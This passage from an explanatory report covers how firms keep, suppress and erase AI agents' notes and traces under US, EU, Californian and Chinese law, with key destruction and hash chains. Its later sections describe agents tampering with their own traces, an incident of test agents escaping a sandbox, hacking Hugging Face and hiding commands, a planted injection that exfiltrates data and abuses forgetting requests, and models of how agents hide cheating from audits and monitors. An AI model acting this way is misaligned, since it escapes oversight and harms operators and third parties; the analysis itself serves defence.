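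The version history in Anthropic's Managed Agents would meet only part of that standard, because a firm may be unable to re-create the original after an old version expires or is redacted. A broker-dealer that had to keep such notes would need to export them.

### The Justice Department's memorandum of December 2026

Most companies that use agents are neither broker-dealers nor operators of high-risk systems, so no rule sets how long they must keep their traces. They may still have to explain themselves to a prosecutor. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how federal prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI (now officially called "Super Intelligence" by the US government).

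Attorney General Todd Blanche directs prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did and of what people instructed, decided, warned about and did around it, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026). Prosecutors may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

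Blanche gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under this arrangement, the model's provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Companies often choose it to protect confidential information. The memorandum does not forbid it, but prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the particular use and whether the company kept other evidence.

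Zero data retention covers only the provider's copy, so a company can still have its harness store every input and output on its own systems. *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (Darinor, 2026) recommends saving the assembled input just before each call to the model. Companies short of storage can save a fingerprint of everything and full copies of only the parts that would be hardest to recover, mainly search results and memory entries. But a fingerprint can only confirm that a surviving text is the right one, so it can't be used to recover a lost text.

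A company that chose zero data retention and kept no trace of its own would have only the agent's notes to explain a failure, much like the company in the import case.

Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Poor controls do not usually prove that a company had the state of mind a crime requires, and prosecutors may give credit for a sensible compliance programme that failed to prevent misconduct. But prosecutors consider compliance when deciding whether to charge a company, so a company that cannot show what its agent did loses what may be an important argument against being charged.

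It is too early to know how much weight prosecutors will give to records. Officials quoted in the department's announcement stressed limits on agents' authority, real-time monitoring and independent testing, but did not mention retention. Robinson also points to an open question about companies that deleted data to comply with privacy law.

Suppressing a note is compatible with this test, as it is with a legal hold, provided that the company records when the withholding began.

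### An example schedule

A European employer that builds an agent to rank job applicants might adopt the schedule below, assuming the AI Act's duties already apply. Only the six-month minimum for logs comes from the Act, and the other periods are suggestions. Limits on how long the employer may hold applicants' personal data could shorten some of them.

| Class of record | Clock starts | Kept for | Effect of relying on a 30-day default |
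|---|---|---|---|
| Session traces | End of the hiring round | 12 months | No logs for the last five months of the six-month minimum |
| Original wording of the agent's notes | End of the hiring round | 12 months, or as long as the note is in use if that is longer | The text of a deleted note may be gone |
| Summaries and other derived copies | End of the hiring round | 6 months | Nobody can check which summary the agent was reading in an earlier month |
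| Settings, standing instructions and lists of withheld notes | When the employer changes them | 2 years | Usually none, because the employer holds these itself |
| Forgetting requests and decisions | Destruction of the note concerned | 2 years | A request that exists only in a trace disappears with it |

Unless a legal hold applies, the employer's software destroys the records at the end of each retention period, then logs their destruction. If a job fails or an applicant complains, the records of that job move to an incident file, which the employer keeps for three years after closing the incident.

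The first row shows the risk of relying on a provider's copy. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default is to keep API data for 30 days. If the agent ranks a group of applicants on 1 March, the provider's copy expires on 31 March, but the six-month minimum runs until 1 September. An employer with no copy of its own would lack the required logs for 154 days, and could not give a useful answer to an applicant who asked in June why the agent had ranked her last. The employer can avoid this by exporting each trace when the session ends. Under zero data retention, it would have to record the trace itself from the start.

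The 12-month retention period for notes starts when the hiring round ends because the agent cannot trigger that event. Suppose the round closes on 30 April, and on 10 May the agent asks to stop seeing a note about an applicant's rude email. The employer can withhold the note from the agent that day, but it keeps the original until 30 April of the following year. If the agent had continued to use the note for three years, the employer would have kept it for three years. A request can therefore shorten the time a note is kept, but never to less than 12 months.

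Settings need to be kept longer than traces because an investigator has to know which instructions were in force to make sense of what the agent did. Two years is enough if no hiring round lasts more than a year. Some settings may also be part of the technical documentation that a provider must keep for ten years, in which case the ten-year period applies.

The record of a forgetting request is kept longer than the note so that someone who finds a gap can learn whether the agent asked for the note to be withheld and when it was destroyed under the schedule. The record should identify the note by number and date without repeating its contents. Otherwise the employer would still be storing the note's remark about the applicant's email two years after the note should have been destroyed.

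## Personal data and the duty to erase

A retention schedule sets when a company destroys a note, but the person the note describes may have a right to demand its destruction sooner. In the European Union, this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The customer whose divorce ended up in a service agent's notes can invoke this right. The GDPR protects only human beings, so the agent can't invoke the right, and an operator who refuses the agent's request does not breach the regulation.

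Suppression fully meets an agent's request to forget, but it does not satisfy a valid demand for erasure, because the data still exists. Companies confused hiding data with erasing it long before they had agents. In 2025, 32 privacy regulators working through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which Europe's regulators cooperate, questioned 764 organisations about erasure. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), some organisations let people delete an account or an app but kept the data in internal systems, believing they had complied.

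A person can also request erasure through the agent. The GDPR does not require a particular form, so a customer who types "please forget about my divorce" into a chat may have made a legal request to the company. The EDPB warns that untrained employees fail to recognise such requests and miss the deadline. An agent can make the same mistake, so the harness should send anything that looks like an erasure request to a person who can act on it.

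### Article 17: grounds and exceptions

Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase the data "without undue delay" on any one of six grounds:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
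- The person successfully objects to the use, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller has used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
- The controller collected the data through an online service offered to a child, on the basis of consent.

The company that runs an agent is normally the controller, even if a vendor hosts the memory store. It probably no longer needs the divorce note, since the customer has paid and her reason for paying late doesn't affect later deliveries. If the agent asked to stop seeing the note because it had no use for it, and the company agreed but kept the note for another year, the log of that decision could help the customer prove that the company did not need the data. The company would have to name some other purpose to justify keeping it.

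The company has one month to answer, and can take up to two more if it tells the person about the delay. It can refuse to the extent that it needs the data for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving in the public interest, research or statistics; or legal claims.

For agent records, the exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims usually matter most. The legal obligation must come from EU or member-state law. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems should qualify once it applies, but a US court order or a Securities and Exchange Commission rule does not. A company's own retention schedule doesn't qualify either, so the hiring employer that chose to keep its agent's notes for 12 months can't use that choice to refuse an applicant's valid request.

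The exception for legal claims covers establishing, exercising or defending them, and doesn't specify in which country. A company facing an American legal hold and a European erasure request would therefore have to rely on this exception. It must still show that it needs the particular data, because otherwise the possibility of a future lawsuit would justify keeping almost anything. The EDPB criticises organisations that treat the exceptions as automatic. Some reported extremely high rejection rates for erasure requests, and some kept no record of why they had refused.

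Keeping a record of suspicion can be hard to justify. A Bulgarian police officer said his career had suffered because his employer kept data about a dropped criminal investigation in his personnel file. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that the employer must erase the data and that the man's job as a police officer was not enough to justify keeping it, according to MLex's *Storing staff data from an investigative probe is personal data* (2025). The opinion does not bind the Court, but it should concern a company whose agent writes notes about employees it suspects of something.

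Another case tests whether a controller can ever satisfy an erasure request by adding a note to a record. A man baptised as a Catholic asked the diocese of Ghent to remove him from its registers, but the diocese instead wrote in the margin of the baptismal register that he had left the Church. The Belgian Data Protection Authority sided with him, and a Brussels court then asked the Court of Justice whether such an annotation can count as erasure (*A baptized person has the right to be deleted*, Belgian Data Protection Authority). The Court scheduled a hearing for 30 June (*Hearing*, 2026), and COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, expected the Advocate General's opinion on 1 October.

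Even if the diocese wins, its argument would not easily apply to a company. The bishops rely on the register's religious meaning and its value to historians, and an agent's note about a late payment has neither. A label reading "do not show to the model" would still leave a record of the customer's divorce in the company's files.

### Article 18: storing data without using it

The closest legal model for suppression is Article 18 of the GDPR, *Right to restriction of processing*. While a restriction is in force, the controller can store the data but can otherwise use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for an important public interest. The GDPR's preamble suggests restricting data by moving them to another system or making them unavailable to users. An operator does much the same thing when it moves a note from an agent's working memory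 to a closed archive.

A person can demand restriction in four situations: while the controller checks data whose accuracy the person disputes; while it considers an objection; when the use was unlawful but the person prefers restriction to erasure; and when the controller no longer needs the data but the person needs them for a legal claim. The last situation covers only the person's claims, so a company that wants to keep data for its own defence has to rely on the exception in Article 17.

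Restriction also requires more than suppression, which so far has meant hiding a note from the agent. Reading is a form of processing, so a suppressed note that every support employee can open is not restricted, and the company has to seal it as well. The company should also remove the note from any search index, because software that compares the note's embedding with a new question is still using the data.

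Restriction can also stop a company from deleting data on schedule. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)* lists deletion among the actions that need the person's permission. Software that destroys expired notes every month must therefore skip restricted ones, as it would skip notes under a legal hold. The company also has to tell the person before lifting the restriction.

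The EDPB recommends similar protection even when nobody has demanded it. An organisation that needs time to assess an erasure request can restrict the data meanwhile, and one that lawfully refuses should still restrict or segregate what it keeps. This suggests that an agent's operator should, by default, withhold the note from the model on the day the request arrives, before anyone has decided whether to destroy it. If the request is invalid, the operator can make the note available again.

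### Storage limitation

A company may have to erase data even if nobody asks. The storage limitation rule in Article 5, *Principles relating to processing of personal data* (2016), lets a controller keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. Longer storage is lawful, with safeguards, for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. Calling a store of old agent notes an "archive" does not by itself qualify it for this exception.

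The closed archive therefore needs its own purpose. A company keeps the working memory to serve customers and the archive to investigate failures and answer claims. The archive's purpose can justify keeping a note after the agent has stopped reading it, but only for a limited time, and it may never have justified keeping some of the note's details. One organisation in the EDPB's survey took the longest retention period required for any of its activities and applied it to all of them. A company does the same if it keeps every agent note for as long as its most serious lawsuit might last. Other organisations in the survey did better with a table that listed each type of data with its legal basis and retention period.

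### California and China

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives companies more room than the GDPR does to keep evidence of a software fault. Its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, so an agent's own inference, such as a guess that a customer who changed her surname is divorcing, may fall outside it. The Act also lets a business keep information it reasonably needs to find and repair errors that impair existing functions, an exception with no equivalent in the GDPR. A note in which an agent describes its own mistake fits that exception well.

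Under California's regulations, a business that relies on an exception to refuse a deletion request must still delete whatever the exception does not cover, and may use the rest only for the purpose that justified keeping it. For example, a company that keeps a note for debugging could show it to its engineers but could not let the agent go on using it to personalise replies. The business can delay deleting data in a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it commercially.

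Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law comes even closer to the arrangement that suits agents. It requires organisations to delete personal information on their own initiative once they have achieved their purpose for handling it, stopped providing the service or lost the person's consent, among other cases. If a legally required retention period has not ended, or deletion is technically difficult, the organisation may only store and protect the information. A Chinese operator in that position must suppress the note even if neither its agent nor its customer has asked.

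Article 47's allowance for technical difficulty is a weakness, because a company could build an agent whose memories are hard to delete and then use that difficulty as an excuse. In Europe, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) state that technical impossibility cannot justify breaking the GDPR. The Chinese article also doesn't mention legal claims, so a company that wants to keep a note for a lawsuit has to find legal authority to do so elsewhere.

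### Erasing an entry from a log that nobody may rewrite

An audit trail is more trustworthy if nobody can change old entries. In a hash chain, for instance, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so removing an entry leaves a visible break. An operator that uses such a log for agents' notes will sooner or later have to erase something from it. It can do this by encrypting the notes and destroying keys:

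1. When the agent writes a note, the harness generates a random key for that note alone and encrypts the text with it.
2. The harness adds the encrypted text (the ciphertext) to the log, and calculates the fingerprint from the ciphertext.
3. It keeps the key in a separate store, where the operator can delete things.
4. When a person with permission needs the note, the software fetches the key and decrypts the text.
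5. To erase the note, the operator destroys every copy of the key and adds an entry to the log recording that it did so.

The old entry has not changed, so the chain still checks out, but nobody can read the note.

Destroying a note's encryption key erases the note only if no copy of the key survives. If the company backs up its keys every night and keeps the backups for 90 days, it has not erased the note until the last backup containing that key expires. If it keeps no backups, one failed disk could make the whole archive unreadable, including notes under a legal hold. The company needs a small, known number of copies and a way to delete a key from all of them. The agent must have no access to the keys, because it could otherwise destroy evidence without changing the log.

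One key per note is also too coarse for notes that mix personal details with evidence. If a note records both a customer's divorce and an agent's billing error, the company can only destroy both or keep both. The harness could instead encrypt the customer's details under a second key, but this depends on software recognising those details when the agent writes them, which it will sometimes fail to do.

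Destroying the encryption key does not erase plain-text copies of the data in traces and summaries. The operator has to encrypt those copies too, with keys it can destroy, or find and delete them.

### What the leftovers reveal

After the operator destroys the key, the log still holds the ciphertext, a fingerprint and some metadata, such as the time and the type of note. Whether the company has met its duty to erase depends on whether any of this is still personal data.

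The EDPB wrote its blockchain guidelines for logs that many parties copy and extend together. Parts of the guidelines do not cover a log that one company controls, but the EDPB recommends the same protective measures for both kinds of log. Encrypted personal data are still personal data while a key exists. Once the controller has destroyed the key, the data are unintelligible as long as the encryption holds and nobody copied the key earlier. The EDPB nonetheless advises against putting encrypted personal data on a blockchain, because the chain may outlast the encryption.

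A company can reduce that risk because it owns its log. It could start a new chain each year and destroy the old one, ciphertext included, when the retention period for its last entry ends. The encryption then has to stay secure for a few years rather than forever.

A fingerprint can't be reversed, but anyone can calculate the fingerprint of a guess and see whether it matches. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can try them all within seconds. A free-text note is harder to guess because the wording has to match exactly, but agents often write short notes in a standard form, which makes guessing easier. The usual defence is to mix in a long, secret random value, called a salt, before calculating the fingerprint, so that nobody without the salt can test a guess. The EDPB considers even a salted fingerprint personal data at first, but accepts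 that after the controller deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the fingerprint to the original.

The guidelines also describe cryptographic commitments, which can hide a note even from someone with unlimited computing power. In a scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991, the operator converts the note into a number *m*, picks a random number *r*, and records C = g<sup>m</sup>h<sup>r</sup>, where *g* and *h* are fixed public elements of a group with a prime number of elements. For every other possible *m*, exactly one value of *r* produces the same C, so once the operator has deleted the note and *r*, C could stand for any note. This protection also weakens the audit trail, because someone who could solve the mathematical problem behind the scheme, for example with a large quantum computer, might find a different *m* and *r* that match C and pass off a false note as the original.

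Metadata may identify the customer even if the text is hidden. An employee who reads the entry "account 4417, payment complaint, 12 June" can tell who complained and when. The log should use a random item number instead of the account number, and the company should keep the link between the two in a separate table, where it can delete it.

### Personal data for whom?

An operator may be able to link a fingerprint to a person when no one else can. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this kind of difference in *EDPS v SRB*. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EU institutions' privacy regulator objected that the agency had not told people about Deloitte. The *Judgment of the Court in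 Case C-413/23 P* (2025) overturned a lower court's ruling that had favoured the agency.

The judgment only partly helps operators. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court held that coded data are not always personal data from the recipient's point of view. It also held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, and that the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data. The agency could identify the commenters at that point, so it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

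The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, turn the ruling into a test. Data are anonymous for an organisation if there is, in practice, only an insignificant chance that it could single out the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Suppose the operator gives an outside auditor a list of salted fingerprints to check later that no one has altered the log. The auditor doesn't have the notes, salts or customer list, so the fingerprints are probably anonymous for the auditor. They are still personal data for the operator, which has all three.

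Under the draft, whether the log is personal data for a vendor that stores it on the operator's behalf depends on what the operator can identify, unlike for the auditor. The operator can't rely on an auditor's promise not to identify anyone, because the EDPB treats a contract only as a supplement to technical barriers. It also distrusts the argument that a recipient has no motive to identify people. If the auditor is likely to pass the list to somebody who can identify the customers, the list becomes personal data for the auditor too.

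By this test, an operator that has destroyed the key, the salt, the account link and every readable copy should be left with anonymous data. This is the best available reading of the guidance, but it is not settled. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises regulators for still not explaining when encryption or hashing amounts to anonymisation after the ruling. The draft on anonymisation also leaves aside how to interpret laws that require erasure of the original data. The EU is also considering an amendment to the definition of personal data, which the EDPB opposes, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

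Anonymous data can also become identifiable over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to make it easier to collect scattered facts and match them to a record, and recommends rechecking old data periodically. A company that destroyed a key in 2026 should not assume that the remaining data will still be anonymous in 2036, but it can avoid the question by destroying that data too.

### What people want forgotten and what commercial agents keep

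An operator can erase only the items it knows about, and people can ask for erasure only if they know what an agent has stored. *FORGETMENOT* tested how much users can see. In June and July 2026, its researchers created two fictional people with personal details too unusual for an agent to guess, and had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They then questioned each agent to find out what it had kept. The audit took about 3,800 sessions.

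On average, the memory that users could inspect showed about 20% fewer personal attributes than the agents had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, the agents leaked substantially less, but all five still disclosed some personal information, including details about health and self-harm. An agent may therefore still have a record of a customer's divorce even if the memory page doesn't show it.

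When the fictional users pasted in documents that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 25% more personal and sensitive attributes, and Claude 15% more. When Gemini was allowed to send emails on a user's behalf, stored details reached the recipient at a rate of 31.9%. The company can't erase the recipient's copy. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or disproportionately difficult, but the controller can do this only if it knows who the recipients are.

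The percentages are based on only two fictional people, and the researchers had to infer what the agents stored from what the agents said. The finding that every product leaked data after deletion is therefore more reliable than the exact size of any one leak.

Users also want AI to forget things outside the categories that the law treats as sensitive. For *What should AI forget?*, 146 American adults described 179 occasions when they had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. The researchers sorted these into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences and stigmatised or taboo activities. Two researchers, coding independently, agreed closely (κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The survey accepted only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it can't show how common the wish is.

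The researchers then built a gate called FENCE. A user chooses categories in advance, and the software keeps conversations that touch on them out of long-term memory, while the AI can still use the information in the current chat. In a test with 15 people, participants found this more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. A company also doesn't have to find and erase information from long-term memory if it was never saved there.

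But such a gate could hide an agent's mistakes. FENCE blocks the whole conversation by default, so an agent that mishandles a fee during a chat about a divorce would write no note about the fee either. The company would then depend on the trace, which contains everything the customer said.

### When the customer's note is also evidence

Suppose a customer in Lyon tells a service agent on 12 June that she is paying late because of her divorce. The agent promises to waive the late fee but never enters the waiver, and the company sends her account to a debt collector. The agent later discovers the error and writes itself a note saying that the customer is getting divorced, that it forgot to enter the waiver, and that in future it should enter waivers before ending a chat. On 1 July the customer receives a copy of her data, reads the note, and demands that the company erase it.

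The company may be glad to agree, because the note is the clearest proof that its agent caused the problem and erasing it would look like respect for her privacy. But she has an obvious complaint about the debt collector, so the company should expect a claim and may already have a duty to preserve the note. It should withhold the note from the agent that day, leaving a stub containing only the instruction to enter fee waivers before ending a chat. It should then tell her that the note could help her and offer restriction under Article 18 instead, though she can still choose erasure.

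If she insists, the company can keep records of what it needs for the expected claim, which are the promise, the missing waiver and the dates. It probably doesn't need to keep any mention of the divorce, because the agent's error would be the same whatever her reason for paying late. But her reason is part of the evidence if the company waives fees only for hardship and the two sides might dispute whether she qualified. In that case, the company can keep the full note, sealed, until the claim is over.

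If the divorce is irrelevant, the company should erase that detail and keep the rest. It can do this by destroying one key if the harness encrypted her details separately. Otherwise, somebody outside the team that runs the agent has to make a copy without the detail, confirm that nothing else has changed, and destroy the key to the original. Altering evidence before a likely lawsuit is normally dangerous. Here the person most likely to sue has asked for the change, so the company should get her written agreement to the exact words it will remove. If the debt collector or a software vendor may also become involved, the company's lawyers should check that neither needs the original wording.

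Suppose instead that she has accepted a refund, the matter is settled, and no other claim is expected. The company still wants to keep the note so its engineers can study the error. California's debugging exception might allow that, but no exception clearly does in Lyon. The company has to erase the note and its copies in traces and summaries, unless some other European legal obligation requires it to keep them.

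The company can still record what went wrong without identifying the customer. A record such as "an agent promised to waive a fee and ended the chat without entering the waiver" gives the engineers most of what they need. Adding the date and the amount could identify her, because an employee could look up the only fee refunded that day. The draft guidelines on anonymisation call this linkage. The company should leave both out and accept that the new record is weaker evidence, because nobody can check it against the agent's own words.

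In either case the company has to reply by 1 August. It should tell her what it erased, what it kept and why, and that she can complain to the French regulator or go to court. Its log of the decision should give the item number and the reason, and leave out the divorce. If the company kept part of the note for her claim, and she settles in November with no other dispute in prospect, that reason no longer applies. The company should then destroy the remaining key, even if its retention schedule would have preserved the note until the following summer.

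## Tampering and records the agent cannot alter

The company in the Lyon case can choose which details to keep only if its agent has not already altered the record. An agent that has done something unauthorised benefits from a missing record, because its operators can't find the action to correct or penalise it. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that every agent tested altered or deleted its own trace in at least some trials where the trace was writable, and that some did so because a third party had planted the instruction.

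An incident in July 2026 shows why a protected copy is useful. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrongly expected the benchmark's scorer to audit their transcripts. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

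Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, finds such incidents somewhat reassuring, because the agents left plenty of evidence and still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. But these are only the incidents that somebody noticed. Rein, who works at the AI evaluator METR, recommends treating everything an agent outputs as untrusted, and the systems that record it as security-critical infrastructure.

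### Requests that an outsider plants

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a supplier's web page, and a purchasing agent reads the page and follows them. They tell the agent to send a confidential price list to an outside address, then ask its operators to let it forget the visit, claiming that its notes contain personal details. The request looks the same as an honest request to forget, for example, the details of a customer's divorce. If the operators erase the notes and the trace, the attacker has used their privacy procedure to destroy evidence of the theft.

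Suppression keeps that evidence, but it can still help an attacker by hiding a warning from the agent. For example, the agent may have a note never to change a supplier's bank details because of an email, written after someone tried this fraud in May. If a planted request gets the note withheld, the next attempt is more likely to work. A stub that keeps the instruction would avoid this, so whoever writes the stub has to ask what the note was meant to prevent.

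The trace can help operators spot a planted request because it shows what the agent read beforehand. If an outside page or email mentioned memory or deletion, a person should review the request. The harness can also show the note to a fresh session of the same model, without the outside text, and ask whether the note has the problem the agent described. If the fresh session disagrees, that is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove an attack, because an honest complaint may depend on what the agent was doing at the time.

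The agent's stated reason is a risk if a model helps decide requests, because the attacker may have written it to influence that model. It is safer to have the agent give the note's number and choose a reason from a fixed list. The harness can store any further explanation for a person to read.

### Gans and Holden's model of audits

An operator might respond to the risk of tampering by auditing more sessions. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows why this can deter some violations and make the rest harder to find.

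In their model, a provider trains and oversees agents of several types. The provider moves first by committing to a lottery over evaluators, so a session may get a simple check or one that would expose a violation. It also sets the training objective, including the size of the penalty. The agent knows the lottery's odds and chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it.

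In a simplified version, the agent's payoff from breaking the rule is

g − c − p × d × S

where g is its gain, c is the cost of hiding the violation, p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit finds the violation, and S is the penalty. The authorised action pays zero, so the agent breaks the rule whenever this sum is positive.

In an invented example, the penalty is 100 and an audit always finds a violation that isn't hidden. Hiding a violation lowers the agent's payoff by 20 but reduces the chance that an audit finds it to 10%. Some agents would gain 15 from breaking the rule, and others would gain 40.

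| Chance of audit | Agent's gain | Payoff if it violates openly | Payoff if it hides the violation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 5 | −6 | Violate openly |
| 10% | 40 | 30 | 19 | Violate openly |
| 50% | 15 | −35 | −10 | Follow the rule |
| 50% | 40 | −10 | 15 | Violate and hide it |

With 100 agents of each type, the lower audit rate leads to 200 violations, of which the provider catches 20. At the higher rate there are 100 violations, all hidden, and the provider catches five. The higher rate halves the number of violations, but it also halves the share that the provider catches, from 10% to 5%. A provider that counted only its catches would believe that violations had fallen by three quarters. Gans and Holden also find that an agent that keeps violating can do more harm to third parties as audits increase.

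Auditing every session would not deter the agents that gain 40 here, because they would still come out 10 ahead if they hid the violation. Gans and Holden calculate the deterrent needed by dividing the agent's net gain by the chance of detection that remains after it hides the violation. For these agents, that is (40 − 20) ÷ 0.1 = 200. The chance of an audit times the penalty must reach 200, so a penalty of 2,000 works if 10% of sessions are audited, and a penalty of 20,000 works if 1% are. Such penalties would bankrupt a person, but they can be set this high for an AI agent because they are numbers in a training objective. Gans and Holden therefore conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives.

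If an agent can erase all the evidence for the same cost of 20, it won't be detected and keeps a net gain of 20, whatever the penalty or audit rate. The provider then has to make violations less profitable, make hiding them more expensive, or remove ways to hide them. For instance, it could pay the agent 25 for stopping and reporting that it can't finish the task properly.

If an operator erases any note that an agent asks to forget, the agent can destroy evidence just by asking. When the operator instead suppresses the note and keeps the original, the request does not change the chance of detection.

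### What the model assumes

In the model, the agent must not be able to find out before it acts whether it will be audited. Suppose an agent gains 40 by breaking the rule, gives up 5 to find out whether a session will be audited, and breaks the rule only when it won't be. The agent gains on average unless the provider audits at least 87.5% of sessions, and a larger penalty makes no difference because the agent never incurs it. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the easiest to defeat. The provider can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which sessions to audit after the agent has acted.

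The provider can also train the agent to dislike uncertain scores. Suppose a violation scores 100 with the ordinary evaluator and 0 with a strict one, while honest work scores 60 with both. If the strict evaluator is rarely used, an agent that cares about its average score will cheat, but a sufficiently cautious agent won't. If the agent can hide the violation well enough to score 70 with the strict evaluator, caution won't deter it, because cheating then scores higher than honest work with both evaluators.

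The penalty also has to affect what the agent does. A developer can build penalties into training, but a company that rents an agent can only tell it in the instructions that a violation loses a million points. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its options. They also note that an agent may give up nothing to hide a violation if it uses the provider's computers. Companies that don't train their own agents therefore have more to gain from protecting the evidence than from threatening penalties.

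Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the model gives theoretical predictions and doesn't measure how deployed agents behave. Gans and Holden apply it to the July incident. OpenAI's grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the agents expected at worst to be disqualified and so lose at most the credit for the task. Trying to cheat was therefore never worse than stopping. Hochberg reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. By Gans and Holden's account, the evidence of the main violation survived, and the failures were in the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw.

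Leniency towards an agent that has already broken a rule encourages it to own up, but also weakens the deterrent against breaking rules. Gans and Holden suggest a separate penalty for continuing after the breach, which works only if continuing without leaving evidence is burdensome enough for the agent. For the import agent, an operator could treat switching off the duplicate check as one fault and hiding it as a second, more serious one.

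More monitoring also produces more alarms for people to examine. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds, in a similar model of regulators and firms, that partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion without deterring anyone. Suppose agents tamper with ten of 10,000 sessions a day, and a monitor flags all ten along with 1% of the others, or about 110 sessions in total. Staff who can examine only 44 of these, chosen at random, will find about four of the ten. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.3% of honest sessions, the total would fall to about 40, and the same staff could examine them all and find all ten.

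### Training that removes only the visible cheating

Gans and Holden's agent weighs its options, but training can also produce concealment in a system that doesn't plan. Hochberg models training as natural selection, in which behaviours that earn more reward become more common. In this model, the developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. Hidden cheating then earns more than open cheating if hiding lowers the probability of detection by more than the fraction of the reward lost by hiding.

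For example, suppose the reward is 1, cheating subtracts 0.05, and hiding it subtracts another 0.1. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. On a task that honest work can't solve, open cheating earns 0.05 on average, hidden cheating earns 0.55, and giving up earns nothing. Training will eventually favour hidden cheating, and the share of sessions that the monitor flags will fall from 90% to 30%, although the agent still cheats every time.

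Hidden cheating may take a while to overtake open cheating, so a developer who checks soon after adding the penalty could be misled. The delay grows with the logarithm of how much more common open cheating is at the start. If open cheating starts out 10,000 times as common as hidden cheating instead of 100 times, the delay doubles.

In Hochberg's model, a larger penalty also doesn't make honesty more attractive if the monitor flags honest work as often as hidden cheating, because it hurts both equally. Two other measures, removing all reward for cheating and rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, don't always favour concealment. The developer has to check some of those reports so that agents don't give up on tasks they could finish.

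The same thing could happen to an agent's notes. If a developer lowers the import agent's score whenever a note admits to a shortcut, the agent will score higher when its notes omit shortcuts, and it may learn to write such notes. It would then have no incriminating note to ask anyone to forget. This is another reason for the developer to score the agent on the full record without penalising candid notes. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the training rewards unchanged for samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalising them might select for concealment.

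### A hash chain with four entries

A hash chain can reveal whether anyone has changed a log entry since the harness recorded it. Suppose the log of the agent's chat with the customer in Lyon has four entries. The software calculates a fingerprint of each entry's text, then combines it with the previous entry's link to get a new fingerprint, which becomes the current entry's link.

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256. Nobody has publicly shown how to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. This example gives each text an arbitrary two-digit fingerprint to keep the arithmetic simple. Each link is calculated by multiplying the previous link by 3, adding the text's fingerprint and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from zero.

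| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of text | Calculation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks about a late fee | 31 | 3 × 0 + 31 = 31 | 31 |
| 2 | Agent promises to waive the fee | 58 | 3 × 31 + 58 = 151 | 51 |
| 3 | Customer says she is getting divorced | 12 | 3 × 51 + 12 = 165 | 65 |
| 4 | Agent ends the chat without entering the waiver | 77 | 3 × 65 + 77 = 272 | 72 |

Now the company redacts the third entry by deleting the text about the divorce but keeping its fingerprint, 12. An auditor who recalculates the links still gets 31, 51, 65 and 72, so the chain verifies. The auditor can check the text of the other three entries against their fingerprints, and can see that a third entry existed.

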